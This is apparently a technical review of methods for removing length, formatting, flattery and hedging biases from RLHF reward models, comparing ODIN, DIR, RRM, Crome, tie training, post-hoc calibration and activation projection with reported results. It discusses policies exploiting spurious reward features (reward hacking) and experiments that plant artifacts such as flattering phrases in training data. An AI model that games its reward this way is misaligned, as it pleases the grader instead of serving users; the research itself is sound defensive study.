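| Data | Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy when the longer response won | Accuracy when the shorter response won | Gap in points |
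|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Ordinary | 0.45 | 86.8% | 39.3% | 47.5 |
| OpenAssistant | ODIN | −0.03 | 82.4% | 45.4% | 37.0 |
| WebGPT | Ordinary | 0.51 | 80.6% | 35.8% | 44.7 |
| WebGPT | ODIN | −0.07 | 54.9% | 61.0% | −6.0 |
| WebGPT | ALBM | −0.02 | 69.5% | 53.5% | 16.1 |

ODIN brought the correlation close to zero on both datasets. Most of the gap remained on OpenAssistant, but on WebGPT it reversed slightly. A near-zero correlation is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will choose between two answers to the same prompt, which matters more for best-of-N and algorithms such as GRPO.

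These figures support the objection less than Bu and colleagues suggest. They call a pair "length-sensitive" if the longer response won and "length-neutral" if the shorter one did, so the categories depend on the outcome rather than on what the prompt asked for. Any reward model that relies less on length will tend to do worse on pairs the longer response won and better on the others. The fall in accuracy from 80.6 to 54.9 per cent therefore doesn't show that prompts needing long answers suffered. The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence of harm, although some of it may come from agreeing less often with raters who favoured length for its own sake.

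A separate test with real differences between prompts provides more direct support. It used questions from four advice forums, lengthening the preferred answer and shortening the rejected one, then doing the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. ODIN relied little on length in any forum. ALBM's reliance on length more closely followed the correlation between human ratings and length, though four forums are a small sample for establishing such a pattern.

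ALBM stands for Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation. It keeps ODIN's two heads, its length loss and its orthogonality loss, and adds a third head that reads only the prompt and outputs a weight w(x):

reward = r_Q(x, y) + w(x) · r_L(x, y).

The length reward therefore stays in use during reinforcement learning, but its weight depends on the question. Policies trained with ALBM wrote 228 tokens on average, compared with 261 for those trained with the ordinary reward model and 206 for those trained with ODIN. With GPT-4o as the judge, the ALBM policy beat the ordinary one on 37 per cent of prompts and lost on 28 per cent, while the ODIN policy beat the ordinary one on 28 per cent and lost on 31 per cent. The ALBM policy wrote longer answers than the ODIN policy, so some of this difference could be due to the judge favouring length.

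ALBM's advantage in accuracy was less consistent. It was more accurate than ODIN in every test, but less accurate than the ordinary reward model when Bu and colleagues built it on Llama-3-8B (63.3 against 64.5 per cent) or Vicuna-13B (62.9 against 63.3), and when they tested it on Stack (59.1 against 60.7). Even when ALBM recognises that a prompt deserves a long answer, its quality head still has to distinguish information from padding.

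### Separating representations instead of heads

ODIN and ALBM constrain the final layer most directly, but the features beneath it can still carry information about length. Three later methods constrain those features. They differ in whether developers must specify in advance which spurious feature to remove.

InfoRM (Miao and colleagues, 2024) doesn't require the spurious feature to be named in advance. It passes the network's features through an *information bottleneck*, a compressed layer that training penalises for keeping information that doesn't help to predict preferences. This is meant to discard irrelevant properties. However, length does help to predict preferences when raters tended to choose longer answers, so the penalty doesn't target it. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that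 InfoRM cannot guarantee the removal of a bias without an explicit constraint on it. When they compared it with their own method, a policy trained against InfoRM averaged 62.80 on nine benchmarks, almost the same as the baseline's 62.83.

CausalRM also works without a list of spurious features. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can't anticipate every pattern a policy might exploit. CausalRM divides the network's features h into a "causal" part z_c and a "non-causal" part z_nc, and the reward depends only on z_c. A bottleneck limits what z_c can hold. A second network learns to predict the raters' choices from z_nc, while training adjusts the features to make that prediction fail. A further loss requires the two parts together to reconstruct h, so that information isn't lost. Yang and colleagues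 report more accurate reward models, better policies on mathematics and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and flattery.

These losses give no clear reason for length to end up in the non-causal part, z_nc. If length predicts the raters' choices, the second network can use it, and training will push it out of z_nc. The reconstruction loss then favours keeping it in z_c, which determines the reward. The reported drop in sensitivity to length may come from the bottleneck instead. Chen and colleagues had avoided this difficulty by limiting ODIN to cases where developers can supervise all but one of the rewards. They cited a result that such factors can't be separated without supervision unless one makes assumptions about the model and the data.

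DIR, Li and colleagues' method, does require a named feature. It penalises the *mutual information* between the reward model's prediction and that feature, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. Mutual information is zero only if they are independent, so it also covers relationships that a correlation would miss. Mutual information is hard to compute directly, so DIR trains a small classifier to predict from the difference between two responses' features, h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂), whether the preferred response is longer. The reward model then learns to give the classifier no more information about the true label than about labels drawn from other pairs in the batch. Lowering all the scores for one prompt could satisfy ODIN's loss but not this one, because the classifier compares responses to the same prompt.

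Li and colleagues trained DIR on preference data in which the preferred responses were, on average, shorter than the rejected ones. On a separate benchmark, the ordinary reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.533 with length, and DIR reduced this only to 0.468. These correlations appear to pool responses to different prompts, so they may understate or overstate how much DIR reduces the correlation within a prompt. After PPO, the DIR policy averaged 66.20 on the nine benchmarks, 3.37 points above the baseline, but about three quarters of that gain came from a trivia test on which the score rose from 32.64 to 55.86. On another benchmark, its answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline.

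DIR had a much larger effect on formatting. Li and colleagues added a small number of training pairs that differed only in bold text or a list, with the formatted version marked as preferred. The ordinary reward model then favoured bold text 89.0 per cent of the time and lists 92.5 per cent. With DIR, these rates were 51.2 and 52.0 per cent, close to the ideal of 50. An artificial preference like this is easier to remove than a preference for length, because the formatting carries no information the reward model should keep.

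In a last experiment, Li and colleagues used DIR to target length and flattery together. They inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right" into 40 per cent of the training pairs, more often in the preferred response, and tested the reward models on pairs where the phrase appeared in the rejected one. The ordinary reward model was 82.6 per cent accurate. Removing flattery alone raised this to 88.6 per cent, but removing both flattery and length raised it only to 84.4 per cent. The correlation with length was 0.48 in the ordinary reward model, 0.42 when DIR removed length alone and 0.44 when it removed both. Each correction worked less well in combination than alone, although the reward model with both had the highest overall accuracy on the benchmark.

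## Training on counterfactual pairs: RRM, Crome and related methods

ODIN and its successors change the reward model so that length has less effect on the reward, while other methods keep an ordinary reward model and change the pairs it is trained on. Most of these methods add *counterfactual pairs*, which are pairs of responses written to differ in one chosen attribute and, as far as possible, in nothing else.

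Suppose a prompt asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. A plain answer gives 100 °C, a padded answer gives the same figure but also restates the question and adds a pleasantry, and a wrong answer gives 90 °C. If the training data only compare the padded answer with the wrong one, the padded answer is always preferred. Let the reward be *a* points for correctness plus *b* points for padding. The padded answer then leads by *a* + *b*, and the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on that sum. Gradient descent starting from *a* = *b* = 0 would increase both equally, so a lead of two points would consist of one for correctness and one for padding. The reward model would then predict a 73 per cent chance that the padded answer is preferred to the plain one, and more comparisons of the same kind would not correct this.

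Two other pairs would. The plain answer leads the wrong one by *a* alone, so this comparison teaches correctness without padding. The plain and padded answers differ by *b* alone, and since they are equally good, the right label is a tie. The usual loss for a tie averages the Bradley–Terry loss over both possible winners:

tie loss = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

where m is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest when m is zero, which here means that padding earns nothing.

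### Why ties work, and which ones to use

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse this effect for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of core features, which determine quality, and spurious ones. Let μ_c and μ_s be the average differences between preferred and rejected responses in one core and one spurious feature. Let Σ_cc and Σ_ss be the averages of the squared differences, and Σ_cs the average of their product. When score differences are small, the solution for these two features reduces to

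weight on the spurious feature ∝ (Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_cs²).

A reward model can put weight on the spurious feature because preferred responses have more of it (μ_s) or because it covaries with the core feature (Σ_cs). Neither quantity shrinks as the dataset grows, so adding data from the same source does not remove this weight.

However, if raters' choices follow a Bradley–Terry model that uses only the core feature, the two terms in the numerator cancel and the spurious feature gets no weight, however strongly it correlates with quality. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) makes the same point about linear predictors in general. Lasting reliance on length must therefore have another cause. Raters may reward length itself, or the reward model may use length as a proxy for some part of quality that it misses. Both seem likely in practice.

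A tie between responses that differ only in the spurious feature adds to Σ_ss. It adds nothing to the other terms, because the core features are equal and each response wins half the time. The denominator grows, so the spurious weight shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The core feature's weight approaches the value it would have had without the spurious feature.

A tie has no effect on training if the model already scores both responses equally, and its effect grows with the difference m between the scores, because the slope of the tie loss is ½ tanh(m/2). In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore pick the ties on which the current model's scores differ most. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two tasks. In the first, the model recommends one of two hotels, and seven irrelevant fields, such as the age of the building, point to the better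 hotel in training but to the worse one in the test. Accuracy was 92.1 per cent with 500 selected ties and 74.6 per cent with 500 random ones. In the second, safe responses usually contain more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4 per cent with selected ties and 59.3 per cent with random ones.

In both tasks the experimenters had planted the spurious features and knew how to change them without changing quality. *Selective Tie Learning* leaves open how to construct reliable ties in ordinary text. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the earlier paper, pointed out that developers can observe only whether two responses look equally good after careful inspection, not whether they are. Training on ties chosen this way can remove reliance on features that fool a hasty judge, but not on those that also fool a careful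 one. The reply accepted this limitation.

### Separating content from verbosity

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) builds pairs much like those in the boiling-water example. In its causal diagram, the prompt leads to content and length, which influence each other. Together they produce the response, which determines the reward. The method aims to stop length from affecting the reward while preserving the effect of content.

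Kim and colleagues took 699,000 preference pairs, kept those in which the preferred response was clearly longer, and sampled 50,000. GPT-4o-mini then wrote two kinds of variant. *Content-fixed* variants keep the meaning but change the length, for example by adding or deleting filler. *Length-fixed* variants keep the length but change the content, for example by removing or replacing details. A classifier checked whether the content-fixed variants had kept their meaning.

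The content-fixed variants can also be used to test a reward model for length bias. Suppose the model prefers a long response A to a short response B, but prefers B to a version of A cut to B's length. Its first choice then seems to have depended on length. Kim and colleagues called a pair length-biased if the choice reversed for more than half of its variants, and 47 per cent of their pairs were. They had selected pairs in which the longer response won, so the figure does not describe preference data in general.

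For each reversal, they added a training pair in which B beats the shortened A. They also added pairs in which a response beats its own degraded version of equal length. The resulting 412,000 pairs trained the reward model with a margin loss,

loss = max(0, m − r(preferred) + r(rejected)),

which falls to zero once the preferred response leads by the margin m. No person compared B with the shortened A. The label comes from the second verdict of the reward model under test, and if the shortening removed something useful, the label may be wrong.

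The retrained reward model no longer favoured length, but it was not clearly better at judging content. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter response, accuracy rose from 24.9 to 49.3 per cent. On RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs in which one response is known to be better, average accuracy rose from 48.6 to 50.6 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent on both. Accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions fell from 71.8 to 49.1 per cent.

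The policy results are better than these figures suggest. Kim and colleagues trained policies with PPO and compared them with LLaMA-2-7B-chat. The retrained reward model raised the length-controlled win rate from 19.0 to 37.2 per cent and reduced the average length of answers from 2,048 to 1,118. Length control may favour short answers too much, but the plain win rate also rose, from 28.5 to 32.6 per cent. Shorter answers alone do not explain the improvement, since a policy trained with ODIN wrote answers about as short and won only 11.3 per cent. The reward model may have learned something from the added pairs about this policy's responses that the benchmarks did not measure.

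### Formatting and style

Developers can construct pairs for other features in the same way. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. In its experiments, adding biased examples to less than 1 per cent of the training data was enough to give a reward model a significant format bias. Best-of-N and repeated rounds of DPO then easily exploited the bias, since changing a response's format is usually easier than improving the response.

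Jargon and vagueness are harder to isolate because they are part of what a response says. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which studies how to diagnose and reduce such biases in preference models, uses pairs of rewriting instructions. For vagueness, one instruction is to write an overview that sounds comprehensive but gives little detail on any point. The other is to write a more concrete version of about the same length, with more depth on the most relevant aspect. A language model writes both versions, so any quirks in its writing should affect them equally.

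Even when the two versions are about the same length, the vague one also covers more aspects, each in less depth. A reward model that scores it higher might be rewarding breadth, which some questions call for.

### RRM: using responses to other prompts

To build any of these pairs, someone must first name the spurious feature. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, tried to avoid this by using responses already in the dataset. Their causal diagram has two possible influences on the preference label. The *contextual signal* depends on the prompt and both responses, while the *artifact*, such as length, bold text or a stock opening phrase, depends on the responses alone. They aim to remove the link from the artifact to the label.

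RRM, short for "robust reward model", shuffles the dataset twice to give each prompt four responses from other prompts in addition to its own two. These six responses form 15 pairs, one of which is the original. Eight pairs combine one of the prompt's own responses with one from another prompt, and the prompt's own response is labeled as preferred. In the remaining six, both responses come from other prompts, and the pair is labeled a tie. If one of these off-topic responses is long and carefully formatted and the other is short and plain, the tie trains the reward model to give no credit for length or formatting.

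RRM uses many more off-topic comparisons than Singhal and colleagues had tried, and adds the ties. To keep the dataset manageable, Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. For a tie, this means a prediction of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3, so the filter is much like selecting ties by score difference. The dataset grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The reward model, built on Gemma-2-9b-it, reads both responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better. The training target is 1 if the first response is better, 0 if the second is, and 0.5 for a tie.

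Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent. The gain came from Chat Hard, a set of difficult chat comparisons (51.5 to 65.6), and from safety (78.5 to 83.9). Reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6. In best-of-N sampling, Liu and colleagues compared the chosen responses with GPT-4's:

| Reward model | N | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
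| Ordinary | 8 | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| RRM | 8 | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | 64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| RRM | 64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |

RRM's advantage grew with N, from 11 to 22 points with length control and from 3 to 5 points without it. The ordinary reward model's win rate was still rising at N = 64, a KL divergence of only about 3, so the experiment did not reach overoptimization. It shows that moderate optimization works better with RRM, but gives no evidence on whether RRM delays or weakens overoptimization.

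Liu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on responses ranked by each reward model. The length-controlled win rate was 33.5 per cent with the ordinary reward model, 48.3 with ODIN and 52.5 with RRM. When RRM was trained without the ties, the win rate was 51.7 per cent, and the score on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, was slightly higher than with them (8.44 against 8.31). Most of the benefit therefore came from the pairs in which the on-topic response wins.

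Liu and colleagues also tested a planted artifact, adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. They trained an RRM and an ordinary reward model on this data. They then sampled new responses, added the phrase to some of them at random, and used each model to pick the best of 8 and the best of 64. The RRM picked responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did.

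Liu and colleagues claim to prove that training on the enlarged dataset leaves no causal link from artifact to label. The proof relies on the labels of the added pairs, but the original pairs remain in the data with their original labels. A reward model can usually distinguish on-topic from off-topic responses, so it could learn to ignore length among off-topic responses and still reward length among on-topic ones. The shorter responses in the table suggest that this happened little, if at all.

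The definition of an artifact also excludes some shortcuts that depend on the prompt, such as flattering users by agreeing with opinions they have stated. In RRM's diagram, such agreement is part of the contextual signal, and the added pairs do not discourage it.

### Crome: naming the good attributes

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the attributes that make an answer good, since these may be few enough to list, while spurious features are numerous and mostly unknown. In the causal diagram for its method, Crome, every answer has causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and format. The true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes.

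A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first lists the causal attributes. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, and the better version wins. An answer that has become clearer may also have become longer, so such a pair could teach a preference for length too. Crome therefore puts the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answers the new question, but they still differ in length. Crome makes ties from the original preference pairs in the same way. After filtering out pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges confidently and correctly, training minimises

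Bradley–Terry loss on original and rewritten pairs + λ · tie loss on neutral pairs,

with λ set to 1. (The published formula has one minus sign too many in front of the tie loss, which would drive the scores apart.)

The approaches differ in what developers have to know beforehand:

| Method | What developers specify | Added pairs and their labels |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The spurious feature (length) | Shortened answer loses to its rival; degraded answer of equal length loses to the original |
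| Tie training, Moya and colleagues | The spurious features | Equally good answers that differ in those features tie |
| RRM, Liu and colleagues | No feature, but artifacts must not depend on the prompt | On-topic answer beats off-topic answer; two off-topic answers tie |
| Crome, Srivastava and colleagues | The causal attributes, listed by a language model | Answer with one attribute improved wins; the same answers under an unrelated question tie |

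Srivastava and colleagues trained all their reward models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. With Gemma-2-9B-IT as the base and a reward model that reads both responses together, accuracy on RewardBench was as follows:

| Reward model | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.22 | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 |
| RRM | 82.54 | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 |
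| Crome | 87.84 | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 |

Crome's average accuracy was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's across all six combinations of base model and reward-model type. Crome was more accurate on safety and reasoning in all six, but less accurate on Chat Hard in three. Much of its advantage may therefore come from extra training on what makes an answer safe or correct, which would raise accuracy even if the reward model relied on style as much as before.

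The reWordBench benchmark tests robustness more directly. It rewrites RewardBench's examples in ways that keep the meaning, such as paraphrasing, changing punctuation or adding irrelevant text. Crome was the most accurate on 21 of 23 such changes, none of which it had been trained on. But a reward model that is more accurate to begin with will usually stay more accurate after rewording, so the share of accuracy lost is a better measure of how much the surface changes matter. In one version of the experiment, where a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, wrote the counterfactuals, accuracy fell from 80.6 to 60.0 per cent for the ordinary reward model (a loss of 26 per cent), from 82.5 to 64.7 for RRM (22 per cent) and from 85.2 to 67.9 for Crome (20 per cent). RRM therefore achieved most of the reduction in loss that Crome did.

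The best-of-N results allow a similar check. Srivastava and colleagues sampled responses to 2,985 prompts, let each reward model choose one, and asked GPT-4 to compare the choices:

| N | Crome's choice wins | RRM's choice wins | Ties | Crome's share of comparisons without a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.0% | 14.1% | 57.8% | 66% |
| 8 | 34.4% | 17.2% | 48.5% | 67% |
| 16 | 41.1% | 20.4% | 38.5% | 67% |
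| 32 | 45.5% | 22.0% | 32.5% | 67% |

Crome's lead over RRM grew from 14 to 23 points as N increased, but only because ties became rarer, presumably because the two reward models chose the same response less often. Excluding ties, Crome won two thirds of the comparisons at every N. Srivastava and colleagues interpret such gains as robustness to rare spurious features, which tend to appear only among many samples. But if these features hurt RRM more than Crome, Crome's share of wins excluding ties should have risen too. That share was also about two thirds against the ordinary reward model at every N. In two other best-of-N tests, the responses Crome chose solved more school mathematics problems and complied with fewer harmful requests. The gap on harmful requests widened with N, while the refusal rate on harmless requests stayed similar.

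These results show that developers can reduce the influence of some surface features without naming them, but not how much influence remains. reWordBench covers only 23 changes, and a policy may exploit features outside that set. Srivastava and colleagues stopped at N = 32 and did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, so Crome's effect on residual overoptimization is unknown.

Crome's theoretical argument has a similar gap. Under idealised assumptions, the paper proves that the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of causal attributes and grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious ones. One assumption is that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one, but the paper's stated reason for adding the neutral pairs is that it can.

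### Reweighting the pairs that already exist

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) changes how much each existing pair counts instead of adding new responses. It sets each pair's weight using an estimate of how increasing that weight would change the reward model's performance on a benchmark.

The benchmark, RM-Bench, presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The right answer has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, both answers have the same style on the Normal split, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style on the Hard split. A Gemma 2 9B reward model trained on 74,508 ordinary pairs was 87.6 per cent accurate on Easy, 70.6 per cent on Normal and 42.4 per cent on Hard, so it relied heavily on style.

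Wang and colleagues sampled many slightly altered copies of this network and calculated, for each split i and training pair j,

susceptibility χ_ij = −covariance(loss on split i, loss on pair j − average training loss).

If copies that do badly on a pair also tend to do badly on the Hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve the Hard split. The weights follow from a target dμ, the desired change in the loss on each split:

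weight of pair j = 1 + α (χ⁺ dμ)_j,

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of susceptibilities and α sets the strength. With the target (2, −1, −2), the weights should make the Easy split worse and the other two better. About 5 per cent of pairs received negative weights, and for these Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses.

After retraining, accuracy on the Hard split rose by 14.2 points to 56.6 per cent, while accuracy on the Easy split fell by 14.0 points to 73.6 per cent. Accuracy on the Normal split, where style does not help, fell by 1.5 points. The reward model therefore relied less on style but became no better at judging content. Its score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell by 1.4 points. The gap between Easy and Hard disappeared in chat but stayed at 44 points in code.

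The reweighting did more than penalise length. A version based on length alone overcorrected, leaving accuracy higher on Hard than on Easy, and its RewardBench 2 score fell much more. The weights correlated only modestly with the difference in word count (−0.23). Among pairs of similar length, they had almost no correlation with lists, headers or numbering, so the reweighting did not separately correct for formatting. Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also worked for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 27 billion parameters and partly for Llama 3.1 8B, so they seem to reflect the data as well as the particular model.

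The largest side effect was a drop in accuracy on requests that sound dangerous but should be answered, from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent on the Easy split. The wrong response to these requests is a refusal, which is usually short, so a reward model that has learned to penalise long answers will tend to score the refusal higher. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which a short refusal was the rejected response, and confirmed this with an ablation.

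This method does not require developers to name a feature, but using RM-Bench determines the features anyway, because it varies length and Markdown by design. RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, and Wang and colleagues consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose the settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent check.

### Limits of counterfactual pairs

Every method that rewrites text depends on the rewrite changing only what it should. Srivastava and colleagues tried to make ties by paraphrasing answers and found that the content could change along with the style. They also rewrote rejected answers to match the content of preferred ones, but the match was imperfect, and changing the content also altered some of the style. The second kind of tie still gave the best results on reWordBench, while ties made by placing answers under unrelated questions gave the best results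 on RewardBench.

The problem is older than reward models. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns that counterfactual examples can introduce new spurious correlations, especially when an automated system writes them. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) shows that augmentation can fail to stop a predictor from relying on a spurious feature if the editor has to guess the context behind an example. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) examines a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second. Crowd workers had edited the sentences to reverse the labels, and their edits strengthened two known shortcuts, the number of shared words and the presence of a negation.

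Joshi and He also showed that edits that change only some of the robust features can make a model discard the others. In their setup, a label y is +1 or −1, and each feature is Gaussian with a mean proportional to y. Some features are robust and others spurious, and least-squares regression predicts y from all of them. In the ideal case, an editor reverses the label of every example by shifting all the robust features to the opposite mean. Each spurious feature then appears equally often with both labels, so it no longer predicts y and receives zero weight. If the editor shifts only half of the robust features, the other half stay the same when the label changes, as the spurious features do. They also stop predicting y, and regression discards them along with the spurious ones.

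Whether this loss outweighs the benefit depends on how much of the robust signal the edits cover. For robust and spurious features of equal strength, Joshi and He conclude that augmentation does harm if the edited features carry less than about 77 per cent of the squared signal. Calculating directly from their definitions gives a threshold of 50 per cent, which is lower but still hard to meet for anyone who can't list every good feature. They also saw harm in experiments with the language model RoBERTa, where training on edits that insert words gave 55.0 per cent accuracy on edits involving negation, compared with 69.3 per cent for training on the same amount of unedited data.

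The argument also applies to reward models, with one change, because they learn from comparisons. A pair that differs only in factuality carries no information about tact, so it doesn't directly suppress it, but the ties in RRM and Crome can. Both answers in such a tie were written for a different question, yet they may differ in clarity, grammar or internal consistency, which a reader can judge without knowing that question. Labelling them a tie trains the reward model to give these qualities no credit. This could explain why RRM lost four points on reasoning, since a reader can often spot faulty arithmetic from the answer alone. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain a lack of improvement better than a decline. The evidence is mixed, however, because RRM slightly improved reasoning when Srivastava and colleagues trained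 it on different data. Crome's rewritten pairs can restore credit for a quality that the ties suppress, but only if the language model listed that quality.

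## Correcting a finished reward model: calibration and probe removal

Two-headed reward models and counterfactual pairs both require training a reward model. Many developers use one that someone else trained, and they can more easily correct its scores. One way is to estimate how much reward tends to go with each length, using responses the model has already scored, and subtract that amount from each response's score. Another is to find a direction in the network's activations that represents length and remove it.

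### Subtracting the reward expected at each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward model's score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(len(y)).

They also assume that true quality is unrelated to length. Short and long answers should then have the same average quality, and any gap between their average scores must come from the bonus. The simplest version of the method averages the scores of all responses within a fixed distance of a given length. A narrow range of lengths contains too few responses for a stable average, while a wide one hides real changes in the bonus.

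Huang and colleagues therefore prefer *locally weighted regression*. To find the expected score at length ℓ, it takes a set fraction of the responses, those closest to ℓ in length, and fits a straight line to their scores, giving the closest ones the most weight. The value of that line at ℓ is the estimate. Several further rounds reduce the weight of responses far from the fitted curve, so that a few extreme scores cannot distort it. If m(ℓ) is the resulting curve, the calibrated reward is

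r_cal(x, y) = r(x, y) − m(len(y)).

Suppose the curve m is 1.0 at 200 tokens and 1.6 at 400. A 200-token answer scores 1.4 and a 400-token answer scores 1.7, so the longer one leads by 0.3. The curve predicts a lead of 0.6 from length alone, so after calibration the shorter answer leads by 0.3.

Calibration needs no new labels and takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 scored responses on one processor. Huang and colleagues tested it on 33 reward models using RewardBench. The average absolute rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. Subtracting a fixed 0.001 points per character reduced it only to 0.209. Reward models use different scales, so a fixed penalty can be too weak for one and too strong for another. Calibration improved accuracy for most models and lowered it by at most about one point for the others. The average gain of 3.11 points in the paper's abstract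 comes from combining calibration with the fixed penalty.

They also used calibrated scores to train policies with DPO, taking the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses to each prompt as a preference pair. Calibrating the scores raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and about 7 points for Gemma-2-9b-it. The fixed penalty achieved most of that gain.

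Calibration makes the strong assumption that quality is unrelated to length. If longer answers tend to contain more information, as Hu and colleagues argue, calibration removes credit they deserve. Calibrating for formatting has the same problem. Huang and colleagues did this by fitting a curve to the number of headers, lists and bold phrases, and gained 1.86 points on RewardBench. FiMi-RM, a later method by Zhao and colleagues, also fits a non-linear relation between length and reward.

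### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal state instead of its score. Let h be the vector of final-layer activations at the last token of a response, from which the reward head computes the score. They collect these vectors for long and short correct answers to the same questions and take the difference of the means:

p = (mean of h for long answers − mean of h for short answers), scaled so that p · p = 1.

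They then remove the part of each activation vector that lies along this direction:

h_new = h − α (p · h) p.

With α = 1, nothing remains along p. To remove several biases at once, they first make the directions perpendicular to one another.

If the reward head is linear with weights w, the correction changes the score from w · h to w · h − α (p · h)(w · p). The change is large only if both the response's component along p and the head's weight on p are large. Setting α = 1 is equivalent to making w perpendicular to p, much as ODIN's orthogonality loss pushes its quality head to be perpendicular to its length head during training.

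Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from the recent Skywork-Reward-V2 series, another recent one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one from OpenAssistant built on the language model DeBERTa. For the length test, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset many times to get a correct and an incorrect answer to each problem, both averaging under 200 words. The same model then rewrote the correct answers to be more verbose, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

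| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before and after removal | Verbose correct answer, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3%, 78.9% | 67.5%, 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9%, 84.5% | 71.0%, 81.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2%, 75.3% | 67.7%, 69.8% |

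The older model favoured verbose answers. It could not tell right answers from wrong ones when their lengths were similar, and its 83.7 per cent accuracy on verbose answers disappeared once projection removed the length direction. The four newer models had the opposite bias. The one from the Allen Institute scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one in 44 per cent of cases. A reward model may reasonably penalise padding, but not so heavily that a wrong answer outscores a correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this overcorrection to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Projection closed most of the gap for three of the newer models but made no significant difference to the fourth, Skywork's Llama model, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

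### Hedging, stated confidence and answer order

To test how reward models treat expressions of uncertainty, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before answers to questions from four benchmarks. When the correct answer had this hedge and the incorrect one did not, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the others. After they removed the hedging direction, the drop was between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

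The correction removed the reward models' general dislike of hedging and exposed a weaker signal of how reliable their own judgement was. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Skywork's Llama model had preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged version almost every time, whether or not it could identify the correct answer itself. After the correction, it preferred the direct version in 65.4 per cent of cases where it could identify the answer and 33.7 per cent of cases where it couldn't.

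Removing a direction can also destroy information. In another test, Fein and colleagues appended a low, medium or high confidence rating to each correct answer and checked which rating the reward model preferred. A well-calibrated model should prefer high confidence when it can pick out the correct answer and low confidence when it can't. For Skywork's larger Qwen model, fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred rating and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork's Llama model, which was initially better calibrated, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged. The right strength depends on the reward model, so finding it requires questions with known answers.

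All five reward models were more accurate when the correct option appeared in certain positions in a multiple-choice list, and correcting for this had uneven results. On school mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for the DeBERTa model but stayed at about 7.6 for Skywork's Llama model.

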